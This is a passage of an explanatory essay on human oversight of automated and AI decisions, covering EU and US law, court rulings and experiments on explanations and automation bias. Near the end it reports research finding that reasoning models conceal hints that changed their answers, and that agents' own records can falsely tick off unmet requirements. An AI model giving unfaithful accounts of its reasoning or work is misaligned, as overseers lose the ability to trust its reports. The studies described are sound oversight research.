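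The memo came during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and tried to label it a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld such a designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). An assurance about fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the Minab strike either, because people were still formally in charge of it.

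Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, it urges states to train personnel to understand their systems' capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements in context and reduce automation bias. Such training would address what the Patriot crews lacked and what some of Central Command's staff seem to have misunderstood about Maven. However, the declaration is not binding and does not limit how many targets one reviewer may handle. A requirement that someone examine a recent image of every fixed site before adding it to a strike list would be narrower, but an inspector could check afterwards whether anyone had done so.

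## Laws that require human oversight and explanation

The Pentagon's directive never defines "appropriate" human judgement. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, is more specific about what an overseer must be able to do. Its main provision on oversight, Article 14, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Many of these are listed in Annex III, including systems for deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and helping judges interpret facts and law.

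### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the Act, gives the current text. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

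| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
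| (e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts safely |

Clause (a) is mostly about reliability. Under it, a caseworker using MiDAS would have needed to know that the system averaged wages over a quarter. The clause does not expressly require anyone to know how a system works internally or why it gave a particular output. European law therefore seems to allow a person to oversee a system without understanding its reasoning.

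Clause (c) comes closer to requiring reasons for a score, because an overseer who misreads the score cannot judge it. But Dutch reviewers could have interpreted a high score correctly without knowing the reasons for it, if someone had told them that it was not evidence of fraud.

Clause (b) names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. But it requires only awareness of the bias, and Skitka's students showed the bias even though they knew their aid could fail. An agency could probably comply by adding a slide to a training course. A stronger clause would have required agencies to measure how many of the system's errors their staff catch.

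Polish clerks already had the power in clause (d), and they changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Clause (e) suits a machine that could injure someone better than it suits a benefits score, because stopping a scoring system means suspending a programme, which is a decision for managers.

A further paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's experiment, but those pairs worked together. Separate checks may work better if neither person knows the other's answer. EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

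### Providers and deployers

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. At US Central Command, some staff thought Maven checked the age of its data, while Palantir said this was not its job. The Act's rule would not have applied there, but a similar rule that did apply would have given the provider a reason to settle the question in writing.

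The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the same guide, lists the deployer's duties. Deployers must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. Authority provides one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, causal power, and competence and training provide another, epistemic access. The article does not specify the support, which could include enough time or protection from a supervisor who dislikes overrides. It also lets deployers organise their own resources and sets no limit on how many cases one person may review.

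Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This duty might have helped the people whom MiDAS and Robodebt wrongly accused more than Article 14 would have, because it falls on the organisation that can stop the system. An agency could still try to avoid this duty by not looking for errors, but that would neglect its duty to monitor.

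Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to establish a track record when appeals take years, as they did in Michigan.

### The delay until 2027 and beyond

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

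Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that introduces a risk model in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply. A bank's older credit model could stay exempt indefinitely, which gives the bank a reason not to redesign it.

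The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent, so from late 2027 they will have to meet a higher standard than other staff.

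### The right to an explanation under Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure.

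The right applies even when a decision is not fully automated, so it could help people like the Dutch parents, who lost their right to information about the algorithm's logic because a civil servant had handled their file.

It is less clear what the parents would receive. An office could say that a risk score led it to select the file and that a missing signature led it to reclaim the money. This would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was high. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, parents would probably need to know what raised their score.

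Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the article is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it remains secondary to the equivalent right in data protection law.

The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, so on its wording the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A person who demanded an explanation today might well be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

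### The data protection route

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is more useful for now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. All three exceptions require safeguards, and under the contract and consent exceptions people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

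The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation can add a person who approves every decision. European regulators responded with guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. Green points out that the wording of such laws still seems to accept almost any human involvement, so it may encourage organisations to add superficial review.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score but received only a general description, because SCHUFA treated the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

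The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant could not demand the explanation from SCHUFA and the bank usually would not have it.

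A February 2025 ruling (C-203/22) addressed what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit inadequate. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that the company responsible for the automated assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

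A company cannot meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that a company could show how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, by contrast, let a judge consider a score from a secret formula when sentencing Loomis.

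An explanation of this kind might tell an applicant that a monthly income €200 higher would have led to approval. The applicant could then correct a wrong figure, but could not tell whether the system gave income too much weight. The right to an explanation belongs to the applicant, not to the official who uses the score, so an applicant who asks could know more about the score than the official does.

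### An official who always follows the score

Suppose a city offers emergency housing loans, and an outside company sells it a score from 0 to 100 for each applicant. The official in charge may decide however she likes. In one year she receives 1,000 applications, refuses all 300 that score below 40 and approves the other 700.

On a literal reading of Article 22, none of these decisions was solely automated, because an official made each one. Under the SCHUFA ruling, though, the company's scoring would itself count as an automated decision if she drew strongly on the scores. The company would then need to qualify for one of the exceptions, and applicants could demand an explanation from it. This would probably be true even if she had departed from the scores three times in the year.

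If the city calculated the scores itself, the ruling would apply less clearly, because no outside organisation would be relying on them. The case would then depend on whether the official's own involvement was meaningful. It could be meaningful even if she agreed with the score 1,000 times. She may have read each file and written down her conclusion before looking at the score, and if the scores are nearly always right, a careful reviewer will seldom disagree with them.

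The city can find out by planting five files with wrong scores, for example because the system counted a repaid debt as unpaid. A reviewer who catches half of such errors would miss all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If she accepts all five scores, her signature probably adds little protection. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act expressly require such a test.

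Counting overrides is easier, and Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Such guidance could lead to worse decisions, because an official who must override a mostly accurate score to meet a quota will often reject good recommendations.

Even if applicants successfully argue that a decision was automated, the remedy may be review by another official. If that official sees the same file and score, little has changed. The review is worth more if the applicant can add evidence, such as a letter showing that a debt was repaid.

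In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not otherwise define the phrase, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, but keeps the strictest limits for those that use sensitive data such as health records.

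### Homeland Security and "high-impact" AI

In the United States, federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes the memo's main rules and how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has applied them. The article is an opinion piece, and Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often opposes the Trump administration in court.

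The memo sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must assess a system's effects on privacy and civil rights, train the people who use it, let affected people appeal and give the public a way to comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

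Homeland Security's public inventory includes several tools that the memo presumes to be high-impact. The department concluded that they were not, because it did not fully rely on their output when making decisions or taking action. One is a surveillance tower, made by the defence company Anduril, that detects objects near the border, works out whether they are likely to be people and alerts agents. In the department's view, the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect".

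There is a reasonable case for this view. An agent who receives an alert can look at the image and see whether it shows a person, and any arrest depends on what agents find when they get there. A simple motion sensor could also lead agents to a stretch of desert, but few people would say the sensor had decided anything.

Froude replies that agents cannot scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. An alert is plausibly a principal basis for sending agents to a place, even if it is not a principal basis for arresting the person they find. The memo would then apply if sending them has a significant effect on someone's rights, and Froude argues that even an encounter with agents can have that effect.

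Froude also argues more broadly that people cannot act independently of an AI output once they have seen it. That reading of the memo goes too far, because it would make almost every AI tool that informs a decision about rights high-impact, and the word "principal" would mean very little. But the department's reported standard is too narrow, since an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one.

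The European Court asks how strongly a decision draws on the output. This question is more useful because records can help answer it. For example, the department could publish how many encounters began with a tower alert and how often agents looked at the image and stayed away.

Putting a tool in the high-impact category does not ban it. The department keeps the towers out of that category because, it says, people review the output. This also means the department does not have to train those people, as the memo would otherwise require.

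### Green's survey of 41 policies

Homeland Security's argument is an example of what Green warned about in 2022. Green collected 41 documents that require human oversight of government algorithms or give official guidance on it. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about controversial American risk scores.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that people keep their discretion. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of these defines the word precisely. Together, the seven suggest that reviewers should be able to understand how the algorithm works, disagree with it, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

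Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Bail judges make the opposite mistake and reject good recommendations. In the experiments Green cites, explanations did not solve the problem, and in some they increased trust in wrong answers. Algorithms can also change how people weigh the factors in a decision. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score.

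The other objection is that requiring oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. If people believe a reviewer will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether an agency should use the system at all. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective, but when critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service said it was only a second opinion that staff had to review.

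Green also describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but the chief was responsible for giving them such an unreliable tool.

Green concludes that an agency should improve a system or stop using it if the system is so inaccurate that people must frequently override it, or if it ignores something essential to the decision. This is persuasive for Detroit's facial recognition, but too strict as a general rule. A bail score cannot include every reason for missing a hearing, and a judge can easily take a good reason into account.

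Some evidence also goes against the first objection. Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The study covered a period when a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. The staff could check the scores against the details of each call and the family's records.

### The case for individual review

A reviewer who is usually worse than the system at judging cases can still improve accuracy by intervening only when a decision looks absurd. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, including 30 gross errors such as mistaking one person for another with the same name. If the reviewer catches those 30 and wrongly rejects 10 of the 9,900 good decisions, accuracy rises from 99% to 99.2%.

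Review also gives people someone to argue with. An audit might find that a fraud model is wrong in 5% of cases, but that doesn't help a particular parent unless somebody reopens the file. A reviewer who was required to answer the Dutch parents' questions and was able to correct the record could have stopped some cases before they ruined a family.

Another argument for human oversight is based on dignity. Public decisions often require judgement about someone's circumstances, and many people find it dehumanising for an algorithm to make that judgement. But if an official signs whatever the system recommends, people get no more consideration than they would from a fully automated decision, and they may be misled about who decided. The argument therefore supports giving people a hearing before someone who can change the outcome much more than it supports having an official they never meet routinely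 approve outputs.

Green notes that a right to a hearing or other human intervention after a decision requires the injured person to ask for it, and many people lack the knowledge or money to do so. An agency therefore cannot treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its decisions are sound.

### Institutional oversight, step by step

Green does not want to remove people from these decisions. The proposal is that agencies should have to prove their case before they adopt an algorithm, in this order:

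1. The agency checks whether the use crosses a red line. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became.
2. The agency assesses how much discretion the decision requires, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence.
3. If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency tests the combination, ideally on members of the public first and then on the staff who will use it. It goes ahead only if decisions improve and people can do the oversight assigned to them.
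4. The agency plans how to monitor the arrangement in use, for instance by comparing override rates between racial groups.
5. The agency publishes its reasons and evidence, and may use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body has approved it.

The second step leads to different roles for the algorithm:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
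| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows that it helps |

Whether a decision is mainly a prediction or also requires discretion depends on what the law says the decision is for. Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied were close to pure predictions, while sentencing in Virginia also required discretion.

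Testing people and the algorithm together is probably the most valuable step, but Green found no policy that required it before deployment. In Michigan, such a test would have shown, before the agency accused anyone, whether staff noticed the false fraud findings.

Public approval is less dependable. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. For federal agencies, Green suggests the usual procedure for making regulations, in which an agency must publish a proposal, take comments and justify its final choice. The agency still makes that choice, however. Elected bodies can also approve bad systems. The Dutch tax office was under political pressure to catch fraud, and a parliament equally intent on catching fraud might have approved its risk model.

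Another practical problem is that developers may replace a language model before an agency has finished testing it with staff and consulting the public. The agency could keep using one version, or approve a range of uses and repeat a shorter test for each update. Either would be slower than adopting new models as they appear, and during the delay people would continue to make the decisions, with their own errors.

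Approving a system before adoption also does not settle who can stop it later. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that agencies should name officials with the power to override or suspend a system before they deploy it. Naming such an official would help in a benefits office, where the official can report to a manager who answers to a minister.

### Who would oversee a head of government

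It is not obvious who could do this for a president. OMB, which wrote the American memo, is part of the president's own office. The US Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the law that governs federal rule-making, so the public comment procedure would not apply. Annex III of the AI Act does not mention advice to heads of government.

A legislature could provide some of this oversight by paying for a presidential AI system only if an independent body had tested it on past questions and the White House kept its logs. This would extend DiNapoli's idea of conditional funding. A committee with security clearance could review results the public cannot see. A prime minister is easier to control than a president in one respect, because parliament can usually remove the government by a vote of no confidence.

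Green's framework would also limit what the system could be used for. It would have people make decisions about war, because these require a great deal of discretion, and would involve AI only where rigorous research shows that it helps. That research does not exist for most such decisions. Altman's president could use ChatGPT-7's forecasts where they have a proven record, perhaps on inflation, but could not adopt its recommendation to go to war merely because it usually gives good advice.

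All of this assumes that the government formally adopts a system, but neither Lee nor Trump needed it to do so before consulting a chatbot. A legislature can test and approve the system that a president's office buys, but it would struggle to control what a president asks on somebody else's phone.

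## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

European law gives explanations mainly to the people a decision affects. Designers of decision aids often want to give them to the official too, hoping that an official who sees the reasons for a recommendation will accept good advice and reject bad advice. For example, a Michigan caseworker who saw that a fraud flag was based on averaged wages could have questioned it.

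Researchers usually test whether explanations help people catch errors by showing some participants an AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. Explanations often make people more willing to follow the advice, but much less often help them notice when it is wrong.

### Appropriate reliance

People rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. Total accuracy depends on both, so it can rise while people get worse at catching errors, as it did among Skitka's students.

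Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a current language model. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs, specifications and a main verdict from GPT-5.1. One group saw nothing else, and a second also saw a written explanation. A third saw two additional verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. A fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the main verdict was right 75% of the time.

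| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decided correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Main verdict and two separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Main verdict with an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The people who saw the most information made the most correct decisions but overrode the fewest of the AI's mistakes. They were more accurate because they followed the AI more often, and it was right 75% of the time. If it had been right only 40% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 53.4% in the first group and 52.2% in the last. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups.

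The fall in overrides is less certain than the rise in agreement, and a test across all four groups did not detect it. Explanations lowered overrides by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The separate verdicts lowered them more, from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant difference. Neither addition made people noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong.

Mishra and colleagues had expected people to become more careful when the photographs and the specifications supported different verdicts. Disagreement did not affect participants' decisions, but agreement made them more likely to follow the AI. In this experiment, agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had made it equally accurate in both cases. Participants could not have known that, and a conclusion is often more reliable when different kinds of evidence support it, so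 trusting agreement is easier to defend than ignoring a conflict.

### What earlier experiments found

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a flaw in studies where explanations improved people's decisions. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would have improved their decisions too. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time.

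Bansal and colleagues gave 1,626 people help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations did not make people more accurate than just showing them how confident the AI was. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The exception was book reviews, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. People working alone easily avoided most of the mistakes the AI made on those reviews.

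In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with help from a model, a simple formula that only some of them could see. People who saw a short version of the formula were better at predicting its output, so they did understand it, but they were no better at knowing when to follow it. They were also worse at correcting it on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, whose prices it greatly overestimated.

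The formula seems to have drawn people's attention away from the apartment. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the gap almost disappeared. People also corrected the formula better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing it. A judge using the Public Safety Assessment, whose formula is just as visible, could likewise read the file before the score.

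Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI under some conditions. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but they did on hard ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when a right answer earned more money. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that many explanations in earlier studies had saved people no effort.

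*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that this is difficult in most tasks, whatever the explanation. Answers to mazes are unusually easy to verify because anyone can see whether a route runs through a wall, whereas no explanation lets a judge verify in advance that a defendant will miss a hearing.

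### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source gives people something to check besides the AI's own words. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Explanations made them rely more on both its right and wrong answers. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

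People were also less likely to rely on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, so this finding depends on very few examples. It also suggests that training a model to write more consistently may remove one of the few signs of error that laypeople notice.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports similar results for claims about data. In one online experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they saw citations than when they saw no explanation. In another, citations led people to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. However, a person who rates a claim as doubtful may still act on it.

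Sources help only people who read them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations more tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If people check the evidence because they distrust the AI, an official who trusts a system after a year of good advice will probably click on few of its links.

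### A biased AI that displayed its bias

Dutch reviewers could not tell from a family's risk score that the model had counted foreign nationality against the parents. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that telling them might have made little difference.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two in each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

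About a third of the professionals chose without help, and the rest received advice from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system used neither characteristic. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a mark for each characteristic, such as two pluses for being male and two minuses for being female.

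The professionals followed the fair and generic systems about equally. Those who chose without help favoured women, and the fair system removed that preference. Users of the generic system favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality, and users of both systems still favoured the kinds of applicants they had said they preferred.

Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Although the professionals mostly disregarded the advice, it still turned their preference for women into a preference for men.

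The experiment cannot show whether explanations helped or hurt, because everyone who received advice also saw the marks. Participants also earned money for picking strong performers, not for being fair, so a professional who discounted the marks for gender might have lost money. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They understood the defect well enough but had little reason to correct it.

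Participants also asked for guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned how good their decisions or the AI's had been. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clearer rules on overriding, and data on their own performance and possible biases. A bank or a benefits office could provide this data fairly cheaply, since it already records who decided what.

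### Reviewing what an agent did

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as searching several websites and combining the results. A person who reviews an agent's answer usually gets a record of those steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

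One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one, and only three of the people involved noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising the record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as misreading a price on a website.

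In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant step. Participants made 48 judgements with this display and 48 with an ordinary record. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary record to 77.1% with the combined display, or from 35 correct judgements to 37. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that this gain came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

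With the new display, people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. When they caught an error, they took about 230 seconds instead of 271. The study had only 12 people, so the gain in speed could be due to chance. The rise in confidence was only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The checklist was built from the agent's own account, which may help explain the confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display gave that requirement a green tick. An official reviewing a benefits decision from a form that the AI filled in would have the same problem. The form would make each claim easier to find, but the ticks would not be evidence that the claims were true.

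### Tests that could not reveal the fault

Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, as well as read the agent's account of it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI agent to write short Python programs. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks the researchers supplied but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

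Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. Laziness was seldom the reason for the other 43, since participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of that checking could not have exposed the fault. In 23 cases they did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its code. In 40 cases they examined risks specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 of the 35 and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came about in other ways.

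One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it had a hidden fault that made it ignore refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have seemed sensible but revealed nothing. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero, but to choose that test a person had to think about how refunds ought to work.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants "never produced" the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. This overstates their result, because participants produced that evidence about half the time and misread it in five cases.

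Participants' confidence was again a poor guide to whether they had dealt with the fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. A manager will therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

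Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three programs, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, an organisation that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert would have to do so often.

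### Experts and online participants

Many of the people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task and little at stake. Bansal and colleagues recruited theirs through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, as did Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Bansal's participants earned an average of $3.35 for about 13 minutes of judging reviews. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and appraisers. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied on the AI less when a right answer paid more, so a doctor who could harm a patient may well check more carefully than someone paid by the task. But the pressures that Polish clerks described could make an official check less.

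Some evidence indicates that skill helps. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing the task matters more than knowing the tool. The West Point cadets were better than the public at recognising aircraft and followed wrong advice less often. If anything, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment relied on the AI too little.

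Professional pilots shut down a working engine because of a false alarm, but research on explanations is divided about whether experts show automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found this disagreement among studies of similar systems. They think too few studies test the people who would actually use the system. They also report that experts depend less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data.

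Experts probably resist bad advice on familiar tasks mainly because they can work out the answer without the AI, and so notice when it is wrong. A treasury economist may be hard to fool about an ordinary tariff, but if a model's analysis goes beyond what economists can reconstruct, the economist is not much better placed to catch its errors than a worker on Mechanical Turk.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

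An explanation can also misdescribe how the AI reached its decision. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. The formula in the apartment experiment was faithful because it was the model itself. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its answer. This applies even to a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer.

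Researchers often use hints to test whether a chain of thought is faithful, because they cannot simply compare it with what happened inside the model. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early work by Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its stated reasoning.

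Researchers at Anthropic repeated this kind of test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when a hint changed these models' answers, they acknowledged relying on it less than 20% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would see an ordinary argument for the hinted answer, with no mention of the hint.

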